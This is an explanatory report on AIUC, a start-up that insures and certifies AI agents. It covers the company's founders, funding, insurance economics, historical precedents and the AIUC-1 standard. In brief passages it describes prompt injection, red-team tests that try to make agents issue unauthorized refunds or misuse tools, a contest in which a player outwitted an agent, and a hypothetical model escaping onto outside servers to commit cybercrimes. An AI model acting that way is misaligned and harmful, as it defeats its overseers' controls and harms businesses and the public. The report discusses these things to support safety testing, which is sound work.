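# Brandon Wang and AIUC on Insurance, Audits and Standards for AI Agents

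## Brandon Wang, his co-founders and their company

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) is a San Francisco start-up that sells safety certification and insurance for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions, such as answering customers, issuing refunds or changing code. It publishes a standard for agents, AIUC-1, and tests agents against it. It also offers liability cover whose price and availability depend on the test results, as Insurance Journal's *AIUC Emerges From Stealth With $15M Seed* (2025) reported when the company launched. Underwriting means judging a risk and deciding whether to insure it, at what price and on what conditions. Brandon Wang is one of AIUC's three co-founders and was its chief technology officer at the launch in July 2025. The other co-founders are Rune Kvist, the chief executive, and Rajiv Dattani.

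AIUC says businesses feel pressure to use AI agents but hesitate because they cannot tell which ones to trust or who will be responsible for the damage when one fails. The founders think insurance can resolve both concerns and make agents safer. In an interview for Goldman's (2025) Fortune article, *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Kvist said insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk". He also called top-down regulation "hard to get right", and he does not want to rely on AI companies' voluntary safety promises either. The founders have a commercial stake in this view because they sell such insurance.

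### Wang's career

Wang came to insurance from software. He writes in *About Brandon Wang* that he was the first hire at StratoDem Analytics, a real-estate data firm, where he directed the product. Altus Group bought the firm in 2021, by which time he was running another company. He studied computer science and data science at Harvard and dropped out to start Conduit, whose software analysed a user's emails, calendar and contacts to map the user's relationships. He notes that doing this before ChatGPT was "much harder and not as good". Conduit was sold in 2019. The Org, a directory of company staff, dates the StratoDem job to 2015 and Conduit to 2016. It also lists two Harvard degrees for him, presumably by mistake, since Wang writes that his only degree is a high school diploma from Phillips Exeter Academy.

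In 2020 the Thiel Foundation chose Wang as one of 24 Thiel Fellows, young people who receive $100,000 and two years of mentoring to start companies instead of attending college. His company was Dreambound, where he was co-founder and chief technology officer. He left it to his co-founders at the end of 2024.

AIUC's *The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15M* introduced Wang as a Thiel Fellow "who previously founded a consumer underwriting business". The press repeated the phrase without naming the business, and Wang does not describe any of the companies on his page that way. It would be useful to know which business it was, because nothing else in his record involves pricing risk.

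Dreambound is the most likely source of Wang's underwriting experience before AIUC. The Thiel Foundation described it in 2020 as a provider of planning tools and financing for low-income Americans who wanted job training, starting with a course for certified nursing assistants. On a page for employers, Dreambound offered to find and vet candidates and to sponsor their training if they committed to work at the employer's facility for at least six months. A company that pays for a stranger's course has to judge who will finish it and stay in the job, which is roughly what a lender means by underwriting. This is an inference, since neither AIUC nor Wang makes the connection, and he now describes Dreambound as a search engine for career education. If it is right, Wang's earlier experience was in underwriting trainees, which is quite different from underwriting liability insurance.

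Most of the team's insurance background comes from Dattani, who led work on the global insurance sector as a partner at the consultancy McKinsey. He later became chief operating officer of METR, a research nonprofit that evaluated OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. Kvist joined Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in 2022 as its first product and sales hire. He sits on the board of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from AI.

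### Founding and funding

Sources disagree about when the company began. Emergence's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a page by one of the company's investors, gives 2024. Preqin's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, an investment database entry, gives the same year. It names only Kvist and Dattani as founders and lists the legal name as Caliber Labs, PBC, or public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter). Why You Should Join, a newsletter that recommends start-ups to job seekers, also leaves Wang out and dates the founding to late 2024. Startup Intros' *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company*, a directory entry, gives 2025 and lists all three men. These accounts would be consistent if Kvist and Dattani set up the firm in late 2024 and Wang joined after he had finished with Dreambound, but that is an inference.

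AIUC launched publicly on 23 July 2025 with $15 million of seed funding. NFDG, the investment firm of former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, led the round. Emergence, Terrain, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, and former security chiefs of Google Cloud and MongoDB also invested. Cosmos Ventures is another backer, according to *What Will You Build For*, Cosmos Institute's interview with Kvist. *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launches with $15m seed round* (Gallin, 2025) reports that AIUC called the $15 million raise the largest seed round in insurance history. Preqin values the company at $57.43 million including the new money, so the $15 million would have bought about 26 percent of it.

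Friedman's own reason for investing came from GitHub's launch of Copilot, its AI coding assistant. Corporate customers were wary of it, partly because of intellectual property concerns. Kvist told Goldman that Friedman then spent a couple of years looking for an AI insurance start-up. Friedman offered to invest after a 90-minute meeting.

Mann's investment is in slight tension with the company's claim to independence. "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing, it's independent bodies," Kvist told Goldman. But many agents run on Anthropic's models, and AIUC, which tests agents, is partly owned by an Anthropic co-founder and run by a former Anthropic employee. Mann's share is probably small, since he was one of several investors in a round that someone else led, and there is no sign that it has influenced a test. A buyer who relies on an AIUC certificate might still want to know about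 the investment.

In September 2026, Neely's *AIUC $40m* (2026), a short commentary by an adviser in Sydney, reported that AIUC had raised $40 million, citing an interview with Kvist on Latent Space, a podcast and newsletter for AI engineers. It names no investors and does not make clear whether the $40 million is a new round or the total to date. In February 2026, TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), a summary of another interview with Kvist, still gave the figure as $15 million, from an investor it calls "Freeman". If $40 million is the total, AIUC has added $25 million to its seed round; if it is a new round, the total is $55 million. The $15 million figure comes from the company's own release, and the $40 million figure, so far, from a second-hand report.

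These investors are betting on a market that is still small. Kvist told Goldman that insurance for AI agents would be worth $500 billion by 2030, more than cyber insurance. Why You Should Join, which is enthusiastic about the company, cites an estimate of $4.7 billion in yearly AI liability premiums by 2032, less than a hundredth of Kvist's figure.

### The basic terms, through one refund

In February 2024, news spread that Air Canada had lost a small claims case over its chatbot. According to Why You Should Join, the chatbot told a bereaved traveller that he could buy full-price tickets and then apply for a refund of more than half the price. Air Canada did not accept such applications, and the court ordered it to pay him.

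One refund is a trifle to an airline. A chatbot that talks to customers all day can repeat the mistake, though, and the airline may prefer to pay someone else to carry that risk. An insurer's underwriter would then want to know how many conversations the chatbot has, how often it invents a policy, what each invention costs, and whether it can issue refunds itself or only talk about them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it has 100,000 conversations a year, makes a false promise in one out of every 10,000, and costs the airline $500 each time. The expected loss is

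100,000 × 1/10,000 × $500 = $5,000 a year.

The premium, the price the insured party pays for cover, has to be higher than this because the insurer must pay staff and keep money in reserve for bad years.

Bad years are a real worry with software because it can repeat the same error many times. A faulty update could lead the chatbot to promise the same refund to 5,000 people in a week, at a cost of $2.5 million. Insurers protect themselves with a policy limit, the most they will pay under a policy. With a limit of $1 million, the airline would pay the remaining $1.5 million. Insurers also write exclusions, clauses that remove a named kind of loss from the policy. The airline's policy might cover the refunds but exclude any fine from a regulator. Or it might exclude everything an AI system says, which would leave the airline with no cover for its chatbot.

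Now suppose two airlines apply. One has tested its chatbot thoroughly and can expect two false promises a year, costing $1,000, while the other has not and can expect eighteen, costing $9,000. If the insurer cannot tell them apart, it may charge both the average, $5,000, plus its expenses. The careful airline would be paying more than five times its expected loss, so it declines. The insurer is left collecting a little over $5,000 from the careless airline for cover that costs $9,000. When an insurer cannot tell its customers apart, the riskiest tend to buy the most insurance, which economists call adverse selection. Raising the premium to $9,000 would cover the careless airline's expected claims, but it would not bring the careful airline back.

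Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care after buying insurance, because someone else now bears the loss. An airline that used to check every new version of its chatbot may stop checking when the insurer pays for the mistakes. The underwriter will then have based the premium on too low an expected loss. Insurers commonly guard against this with a retention, the first part of each loss, which the policyholder pays itself. If the airline has to pay the first $300 of every $500 refund, it still has a reason to test new versions.

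Standards and audits address the same two problems. A standard is a published set of requirements, for instance that a chatbot must not quote refund terms missing from the airline's written policy. An audit is an independent check on whether a company meets those requirements. An audit before the sale lets the insurer tell the two airlines apart and quote each its own price. Further audits while the policy runs make it harder for either airline to neglect its testing. This is the economic case for selling insurance, audits and standards together, as AIUC does. AIUC's standard is AIUC-1, which the company compares to SOC 2, a widely used audit report on how a company protects customers' data.

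The scheme works only to the extent that the audit predicts losses. If the careless airline can pass the audit without becoming more careful, the insurer must again charge everyone the average price, with the added cost of the audit.

If an AIUC audit turns out to be wrong, the resulting insurance claims would fall mainly on other companies. AIUC partners with large insurers to provide the policies, as The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025) reported. According to the newsletter Why You Should Join, the insurer collects the premiums and pays AIUC a commission on them, possibly with a bonus when claims stay low and sales targets are met. Kvist describes his team to the newsletter as people "with skin in the game", and the newsletter emphasizes that a pure auditor pays nothing when a certified product fails, whereas AIUC ties insurance to its own audits, so a weak standard would lead to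 costly claims.

Under that arrangement, AIUC could lose the bonus, its reputation and eventually its insurers. That is more than an ordinary auditor could lose, but much less than the insurer could. AIUC's commission also grows with the premiums sold, and an agent has to pass the audit before its owner can buy a policy, so AIUC earns more in the short run when more agents pass. The insurers have good reason to watch for this, and the quality of the audits probably depends more on how closely they watch than on what AIUC itself could lose.

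### What Wang has published

Wang has published very little on AI governance under his own name. His biography refers to AIUC only as "a new company in AI safety". His home page has travel photographs and brief comments on things he has read, and two of the comments concern AI agents. One recommends an article by Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, on charging for agents by results. The other is about a $47,000 contest in which a human player outwitted an AI agent called Freysa. "The English language, as it turns out, is a confusing one," Wang writes. In 2015 he co-wrote a book on breaking down age barriers.

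Kvist and Dattani make most of the company's public arguments. Kvist gives the press interviews, and both men appeared without Wang on "Underwriting Superintelligence", an episode of the podcast *The Cognitive Revolution*. Dattani alone wrote *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), which proposes a mutual insurer to cover the companies that build the most advanced AI. Wang may well share the views in these statements, but they don't establish that he does. His main signed statement on the subject is an essay he published with Kvist and Dattani in July 2025, also called "Underwriting Superintelligence".

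## The argument for insurance and the history behind it

Kvist, Dattani and Wang published "Underwriting Superintelligence" on 15 July 2025, about a week before AIUC's launch. They believe that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is getting close. They oppose the West slowing down alone because they fear that China would then dominate the century. They also oppose companies racing ahead recklessly, because they think AI would end up in critical infrastructure and in the hands of people who misuse it before anyone has made it safe.

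They also think recklessness would be bad for business. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist say that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl set nuclear power back by a generation, and that an "AI Three Mile Island" could do the same to AI. Cristian Trout, an AI policy researcher, was consulting for AIUC at the time.

### The incentive flywheel

The founders propose an alternative they call the incentive flywheel. An insurer will lose money if an AI system it covers fails, so it wants to know what can go wrong and which precautions help, and it supports a standard that spells these out. Auditors then test AI systems against the standard. A company that does well gets cheaper cover, or gets cover at all, and can show the result to nervous customers. Its competitors then want the same. Claims also reveal failures that the standard missed, which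 gives the insurer a reason to tighten it. The founders expect this process to move faster than regulation, which they consider slow and often written by people without technical expertise.

They want to apply the flywheel to AI agents, foundation models (the large general-purpose models that agents run on) and data centres. They call for more than $100 billion of investment over five years and $25 billion of cover for model developers. Governments would make some insurance compulsory and provide a backstop, a promise to bear losses above what private insurance covers.

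Kvist's $500 billion forecast for AI-agent insurance looks even less likely because the essay cites the same figure for all business spending on AI by 2030.

### What a premium rewards

An invented example shows where the flywheel should work well. An AI agent has 1,000,000 conversations a year, and one in every 100,000 causes a $5,000 loss. The expected loss is

1,000,000 × 1/100,000 × $5,000 = $50,000 a year.

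If the insurer adds a 40 percent loading, the charge for expenses and profit, the premium is $70,000. If the company then adopts controls that halve the failures, and an audit confirms the reduction, the premium falls to $35,000. The company therefore has a reason to adopt the controls if they cost less than $35,000 a year.

Suppose the agent also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster. The expected cost is $10 million a year, two hundred times the cost of the routine failures. But an insurer with a $50 million policy limit can lose at most $50 million, so its share of the expected cost is only $50,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would be worth $5 million a year to society but would lower the premium by $35,000.

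If that safeguard costs $1 million a year, the company probably won't buy it. A disaster would also wipe out the company's own assets, but if those are worth $1 billion, halving the risk is worth only another $500,000 a year to its owners. With a $10 billion limit, the premium saving would be $7 million a year, far more than the safeguard costs. Insurance therefore needs very high limits to give companies much reason to prevent catastrophes, which is presumably why the founders want so much cover for model developers.

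### Fires, electrical goods and cars

AIUC's founders say that insurers have done this before. Their favourite example is Philadelphia, where, according to Trout and colleagues, Benjamin Franklin solved the city's fire problem through market incentives instead of regulation. In 1752 he founded the Philadelphia Contributionship, which they call "America's first fire insurance mutual", a mutual being an insurer owned by its policyholders.

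Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Philadelphia Contributionship* gives a slightly different order of events, in which Franklin founded a volunteer fire brigade, the Union Fire Company, in 1736, sixteen years before the insurer. The brigade's members later considered selling insurance themselves but realized they were too few to raise the capital. An American fire mutual earlier than the Contributionship had opened in Charleston in about 1735, but a great fire ruined it five years later.

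The Contributionship did change how people built, though. It charged more for risky premises such as malthouses, and after 1769 it refused to insure wooden houses, which encouraged builders to use brick. It also gave money for chimney sweeping and fire equipment. By 1781 it had stopped insuring houses with shade trees, because trees could feed a fire and get in the way of the hoses. In 1784 some owners who wanted to keep their trees set up a rival insurer that would cover their houses. An AI company that dislikes its insurer's conditions could likewise look for a less strict insurer, unless its customers insist on a particular standard.

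Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products, is a closer precedent for AIUC. Trout and colleagues say that insurers funded it, which was true at first. Fire insurers in Chicago paid for the first laboratory in 1894, and they had an interest in its work because they paid claims when faulty wiring burned a building down. Manufacturers later took over most of the cost through testing fees. It is hard to establish how many fires the laboratory prevented.

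The claim about cars needs more correction. Trout and colleagues write that insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959, nearly a decade before federal action, and that the institute contributed to a 90 percent fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century. More than four-fifths of that fall had happened by 1960, too early for the institute to have caused it. The United States had about 24 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in the early 1920s, about 5 in 1960 and about 1.5 in 2000.

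The institute deserves some credit for the rest, but nobody can say precisely how much. The federal safety standards that applied to new cars from 1968 also helped, as did better roads, better medical care and campaigns against drunk driving. The institute began publishing its crash-test ratings only in 1995, more than a decade after the federal government started publishing its own.

Trout (2025) points out in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers also promoted the airbag and then lobbied for a law requiring it. In that case they improved safety partly by getting more regulation. He also says that insurers do not usually cooperate the way they did to create the institute.

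### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the best precedent for insuring a catastrophe. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, about $16.3 billion is available to compensate the public after an accident at an American reactor. Private insurers would pay very little of it. As Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains, they cover the first $500 million at each site. The owners of the country's 95 participating reactors would then pay up to $165.9 million per reactor, including a 5 percent surcharge:

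$500 million + 95 × $165.9 million ≈ $16.3 billion.

The insurers' share is about 3 percent. The owners pay theirs only after an accident, and mostly in instalments of no more than $24.7 million per reactor a year. The industry owes nothing above $16.3 billion. Congress would decide whether to compensate the remaining victims, and the act does not specify where the money would come from. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the Fukushima disaster of 2011, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The American limit for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion.

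The system's biggest test so far came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and litigation costs, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They also quickly advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated.

But that money was for the public, and the reactor still needed cleaning up. The owner's staff newsletter, attached to Denton's memo *Research and Development Related to Three Mile Island Unit 2 (TMI-2)* (1986), put the cost at about $1 billion. Private insurance did not cover all of it. *The Cleanup Effort at Three Mile Island*, written in the early 1980s, reports that the owner had no funds of its own for the work beyond its insurance money. Pennsylvania's governor proposed dividing the cost among the utility industry, the federal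 government, the owner and its customers, and two states. *Three Mile Island-2*, by the local campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, says that ratepayers, taxpayers and the nuclear industry paid to remove the fuel. The regulator required reactor owners to insure against cleanup costs only after the accident. The minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion per site.

The Price-Anderson system was 22 years old by then. It ensured that the neighbours would receive compensation, but it did not prevent the accident that AIUC's founders blame for holding back the industry.

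Trout has better evidence that nuclear insurers understood the risk. He cites a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums that they assumed about one serious accident per 400 reactor-years. A government-commissioned report had estimated one per 20,000. A 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers tend to charge extra when they are unsure, so their higher estimate may partly reflect caution rather than a better understanding of the risk.

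He also reports that American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the $500 million of cover, inspects plants and adds surcharges for those that score badly. Its scores correlate with the regulator's own reports, which suggests that it can tell safer plants from more dangerous ones. However, the pool works alongside a powerful regulator, and it has barely raised its maximum cover in real terms since 1957.

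### Can insurers price an AI catastrophe?

Readers who discussed the essay online doubted that AI catastrophes could be insured. One asked how anyone would insure against a financial crash. No insurer could pay for the collapse of the American financial system, and nobody knows the probability of an event that has never happened. Money also could not compensate for the destruction of humanity.

According to a reply on the authors' behalf, somebody always carries the risk, and private insurers should price and carry at least the first $10 billion before a government backstop begins. The reply added that insurers can learn about AI risks from simulations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail). It conceded the point about the end of humanity, but argued that standards aimed at smaller catastrophes would also reduce many existential risks.

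Insurers can learn from testing how often a model helps a tester with a dangerous request. They also need to know how many people will make such requests in earnest and how much damage those people will do if they succeed, but testing can't show either.

Insurers have a mixed record on other catastrophes. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, they generally included terrorism in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost them $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices sharply. During the COVID-19 pandemic, life insurers did fairly well because they had planned for pandemics, while business interruption insurers lost heavily because they hadn't foreseen long lockdowns. Trout concludes that insurers price dangers well if they have thought of them beforehand and badly otherwise. This is mildly encouraging for AI, since people have been warning about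 AI catastrophes for years. But he acknowledges that policy limits protected nuclear insurers from the largest losses. Those insurers have shown only that they can price the first $500 million of a disaster, which is easier than pricing all of it.

Another objection was that insurance would encourage companies to take bigger risks. The reply was that copays limit this by leaving the company with part of each loss, much like the retention on the airline's refunds. Copays are a weaker deterrent against a $10 billion disaster, because a company with $1 billion in assets couldn't pay even a 20 percent share.

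A third reader said that the scheme works only if AI companies have to pay for the harm they do. This may be the most important objection, because a company that owes its victims nothing has no liability to insure. The reply was that unchecked development could indeed be disastrous and that insurers could help to clarify liability. Insurers can do so in their own contracts, but courts and legislatures decide what a company owes to strangers. In *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (2026), Trout illustrates the importance of clear liability with workplace injuries. American laws made employers clearly liable for them in the 1910s, insurers' inspectors and engineers worked to reduce them, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945.

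### Trout's case for compulsory insurance

Trout's December 2025 paper is the most careful defence of the idea from anyone connected with AIUC. He lists the company as his affiliation and thanks Dattani for comments, though he says AIUC did not fund the research.

He argues that buying insurance can make a company safer overall, despite moral hazard, only if something was already making the company too careless and the insurer has both the means and the motive to correct that. A company may be too careless because it could never pay for the worst harm it might do, which lawyers call being judgment-proof, or because it expects a government bailout. It may also be racing its competitors or reluctant to pay for safety research that they could copy, or its founders may be too optimistic.

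This is why Trout expects insurance to do the most good for rare, very large accidents that hurt people who are not the company's customers. Customers who worry that a product is dangerous can buy a different one, so the market already puts some pressure on the seller to make it safer. People living near a nuclear plant have no such choice. Trout's AI example is a model that escapes onto outside servers while its developer is still testing it and commits several major cybercrimes. Its victims never bought anything from the developer, and the damage could exceed what the developer can pay.

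He does not expect the market to provide this insurance on its own. He proposes that governments require a few leading AI developers to carry about $2 billion or more in cover for named catastrophes, including attacks on critical infrastructure and biological weapons. Developers could not meet this requirement with a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, because it would not be independent enough to restrain them. Ideally, the developers would form a mutual, which would have reason to fund shared safety research and monitor its members closely. If they refused, the government could make insurers provide the cover jointly.

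From his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might cover several hundred million dollars, far less than the founders' $25 billion, at a yearly price of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. A $300 million policy would then cost $18 million to $30 million a year. American nuclear sites pay an average of about $1.5 million for $500 million of cover, so the AI rate would be at least twenty times the nuclear one. Trout expects insurers to refuse limits much above $500 million. Even if five developers split the $25 billion, each would need $5 billion of cover.

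His $2 billion would also leave most of a catastrophe uninsured. He puts the worldwide cost of NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack, at roughly $10 billion. In the invented example above, an insurer with a $2 billion limit would count $2 million of the $10 million expected cost, forty times as much as under the $50 million policy. That would make the $1 million safeguard worth buying, but others would still bear the remaining $8 million. If a government backstop covered that share for free, the developer and its insurer would have less reason to worry about it. Trout warns that a badly designed backstop can create severe moral hazard, and he cites evidence that the federal terrorism programme has made insurers less careful.

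The legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity researcher Josephine Wolff doubt that liability insurers will price AI cover in a way that rewards safety. They point to cyber insurance, where insurers have struggled to tell careful companies from careless ones. Trout accepts much of this but replies that insurers can still refuse cover to companies that lack basic protections, and that even a crude premium based on a company's size would discourage it from deploying AI too widely. Such a premium is a much weaker tool than the one in the flywheel, however, because it gives a company no reason to make the AI it does deploy safer.

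Trout also expects insurance to reduce harm least in small accidents that hurt customers, because customers already punish bad products. This is awkward for AIUC's present business, which began with routine agent failures, such as a chatbot promising the wrong refund, and many of these are accidents of that kind. He thinks insurers can still help in these cases by vouching for products that buyers can't judge for themselves. For now, that is probably the more realistic case for AIUC, which may help businesses choose among agents well before it does much to prevent a catastrophe.

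## The AIUC-1 standard and what its certificate shows

A business choosing among AI agents can ask each vendor whether its agent has an AIUC-1 certificate. The July 2026 edition of the standard has 51 requirements in six areas. The full text is in AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which the company sent that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. Dattani contributed to the submission, but it does not list Wang.

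| Area | Requirements | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another |
| Security | 10 | Stop the agent from acting beyond its authority |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent offensive or deceptive answers |
| Reliability | 4 | Prevent false statements |
| Accountability | 15 | Plan what to do when the agent fails |
| Society | 2 | Prevent misuse for cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction |

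At least five of the 51 are optional, including a way for users to pause, stop or redirect the agent. This is a little surprising, because AIUC recommends in the same submission that banks be able to pause their agents and test whether the pause works.

AIUC built the standard partly from older frameworks. Fieldguide (2026), an audit software company with a certificate, lists several, including ISO 42001, an international standard for how companies manage AI; the American government's NIST AI Risk Management Framework; and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter by a member of AIUC's consortium of security leaders, adds the EU AI Act. Much like that act, for example, AIUC-1 requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI and to label AI-generated media in a way that software can detect.

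The cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* why a buyer might want more than these. ISO 42001 certifies how a company manages AI and does not cover a particular agent's behaviour. The NIST framework is guidance and does not lead to a certificate. SOC 2 covers a vendor's general controls, but not dangers specific to agents, such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

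Most of AIUC-1 concerns policies, safeguards and records. Six requirements call for outsiders to test the agent for vulnerability to attack, harmful answers, answers outside its job, risks specific to the customer, false statements, and misuse of tools. Tools are other programs the agent can operate, such as a payment system.

The two requirements about society are weaker. Their main evidence is the model developer's own test results, so a company whose agent runs on Claude could rely largely on Anthropic's documents. This is reasonable for a small software company, which could hardly test whether a model helps people make biological weapons better than Anthropic can. But it means an AIUC-1 certificate adds little to what was already known about the risk of the catastrophes the founders worry about.

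### The July 2026 revision

AIUC updates the standard every quarter. In July 2026 it added two mandatory requirements for coding agents, which write and change software. Under one of them, the company behind the agent should detect passwords, access keys and other secrets that users paste into a prompt, store them safely, and keep them out of the code the agent writes.

The other concerns the security of that code. Among other things, the company should check that any software package the agent suggests exists. AI models sometimes invent package names, and an attacker can publish malicious software under an invented name and wait for someone to install it. Such failures probably prompted the new requirements. AIUC also had a commercial reason to cover them, since coding companies were becoming customers. Lovable, whose AI builds apps from written descriptions, received its certificate in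 August 2026, and the coding tool Cursor also has one.

### From a requirement to a test

AIUC illustrates the standard with an agent that tries to issue an unauthorized refund. Under requirement D003, companies must prevent an agent's tool calls from "executing unauthorized actions". To meet it, a company should let the agent use only approved tools, limit how often it can use them and how much money it can move, and record each use. Human approval for sensitive actions is an optional supplementary control.

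The evidence for D003 is the configuration that restricts the tools, the limits themselves and the records of what the agent did. D004 calls for outside experts to test the agent at least every three months by trying to make it take unauthorized actions, open restricted data or exceed its role. Their report should record what counted as acceptable, what they found, what the company fixed and what risk remains.

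The limits may be worth more to an insurer than the test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent can issue at most 50 refunds a day of up to $200 each. Its refunds can then cost the company no more than

50 × $200 = $10,000 a day,

however badly the agent behaves. But AIUC-1 does not specify how high the limits should be. An agent that can issue refunds of $20,000 might satisfy D003 too, so an underwriter would need to see the actual limits as well as the certificate.

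Air Canada's chatbot would have been a different case, because it made a false promise but moved no money. To address false statements, requirement D001 recommends measures such as citing sources and flagging doubtful answers, and D002 calls for third-party tests every three months. myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, an unofficial copy of D002, lists it as mandatory for agents that produce text or speech. Neither requirement sets a maximum rate of false statements.

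### How certification works

Zeltser points out that AIUC-1 does not define an AI agent, so the vendor has a lot of discretion over which product, tools and data the certificate covers. AIUC did propose a definition separately, to the Financial Stability Board. Buyers should check that the certificate covers the agent they will use.

Next, an outside auditor examines the vendor's policies, settings and records. AIUC accredits these auditors itself. Schellman, an American compliance firm, became the first accredited auditor in February 2026. BSI, the British standards body, offers the same audit (*AIUC Agentic AI Certification*). New auditors start with provisional status and must carry out an audit under observation. The accounting firm Sensiba announced its full accreditation in November (Sensiba, 2026).

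AIUC tests the agent, reviews the auditor's work and issues the certificate. It repeats its tests at least once a quarter, and the vendor has a full audit each year. The vendor chooses the auditor and presumably pays for the whole process.

AIUC both sets the criteria for AIUC-1 and decides who has met them. For SOC 2, by contrast, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria, and an independent accounting firm examines the company and gives its own opinion.

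### What the test counts mean

ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices and voice agents, went through more than 5,000 simulations to get its certificate. The automation company UiPath went through more than 2,000 scenarios, according to *AIUC-1*, an unofficial wiki page. KPMG's data-capture agent went through more than 900 tests. According to CFO Dive, KPMG said the tests revealed no critical or major vulnerabilities. The number of minor ones is unclear.

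These numbers sound large, but they would not be enough to measure rare failures in ordinary use. In the earlier example, the careful airline's chatbot makes two false promises in 100,000 conversations and the careless airline's makes eighteen. If AIUC tried 5,000 ordinary conversations with each chatbot, it would expect 0.1 false promises from the first and 0.9 from the second. The chance of finding none at all would be

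e^−0.1 ≈ 90 percent for the careful airline, and
e^−0.9 ≈ 41 percent for the careless one.

The careless airline would thus have a good chance of a perfect score.

Adversarial tests reduce this problem because they are much harder than ordinary conversations. A weak agent should fail them more often, which helps AIUC tell it from a strong one. But the tests don't show how often such cases come up in real use. An insurer will probably learn that only from experience.

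AIUC does not appear to publish pass marks, overall failure rates or the number of applicants it has refused. Individual customers may be able to learn more, since Moras, writing for Cursor, says the company offers its report, including detailed test results, through an online portal. Vendors can fix problems and retake the tests, so a high final pass rate would not necessarily mean that the tests are easy. The number of agents that fail at first, and what their makers then change, would be more informative.

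An agent may also change after it passes, for example if its maker switches to a new model, rewrites its instructions or connects it to another tool. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that banks should treat these changes as possible reasons to reassess an agent. Under AIUC-1, the vendor must test and approve important changes internally, and outside tests take place every three months. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, since the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

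AIUC told the board that certification does not guarantee safety, and that a vendor's certificate does not by itself show that a bank has set up the agent properly. A bank might, for example, give a certified agent access to payment accounts that the tests did not cover. It would then need to test that setup itself or hire someone to do so.

### Who has adopted AIUC-1

AIUC-1 has spread quickly for a standard that is little more than a year old. UiPath received its certificate in March 2026, Fieldguide in May and Lovable in August. In November, Bramwell (2026) reported in *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification* that the financial software company BlackLine had also been certified. KPMG is the first Big Four accounting firm with a certified agent. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that helped develop AIUC-1, added the standard to its registry.

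AIUC's consortium has also grown. AIUC counted more than 60 security leaders from Fortune 500 companies when Schellman became an auditor, and more than 250 from the Fortune 1000, a larger pool, by the time of KPMG's announcement. This shows wide interest, but it would be more impressive if many of these companies refused to buy uncertified agents, which is a much bigger commitment than belonging to a consortium.

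AIUC's most important partner so far is the AICPA. In October 2026 the two announced a joint certification that they describe as the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's guide for accounting firms, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). Many companies already get SOC 2 reports, so combining the two could make AIUC-1 much easier to sell.

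Zeltser had written that AIUC-1's claim to be a standard rested on AIUC's own authority, whereas SOC 2 has the AICPA behind it. The partnership gives AIUC-1 some of the AICPA's reputation, but it would address his point more fully if the AICPA also supervised the AIUC-1 tests or accredited the auditors. The AICPA also has an interest in judging AIUC-1 favorably, because its members sell audits and a new kind of audit gives them more to sell.

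### The conflict of interest

AIUC writes the standard, tests agents against it, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Zeltser reports that Zack Korman, another critic, argues this creates a conflict of interest at every step. AIUC can attract more customers by making the standard easier or the tests more lenient. The auditors have a similar problem because vendors choose them, so a firm known for strictness may lose business to one that promises a quick and easy audit. Zeltser says such promises have already hurt the credibility of SOC 2.

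He compares AIUC to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond sellers paid the agencies to rate their bonds, and a seller who disliked one agency's rating could go to another. The agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage-backed securities that later collapsed.

The comparison with rating agencies fits AIUC-1's auditors better than it fits AIUC. A vendor can choose among several auditors, but only AIUC issues the certificate, so the vendor cannot switch to a more lenient issuer. It can, however, choose a different standard or none. AIUC is also young and needs customers, which may tempt it to be lenient. A scandal over a certified agent could ruin AIUC, since its main asset is its reputation, but the rating agencies were lenient even though they also had reputations to protect.

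AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest. It also warned the Financial Stability Board that relying on a few certifiers or testing methods could create "correlated false confidence". If AIUC's tests miss a weakness, every agent it certifies may have it, and insurers could face many claims at once.

### Who pays when a certified agent fails

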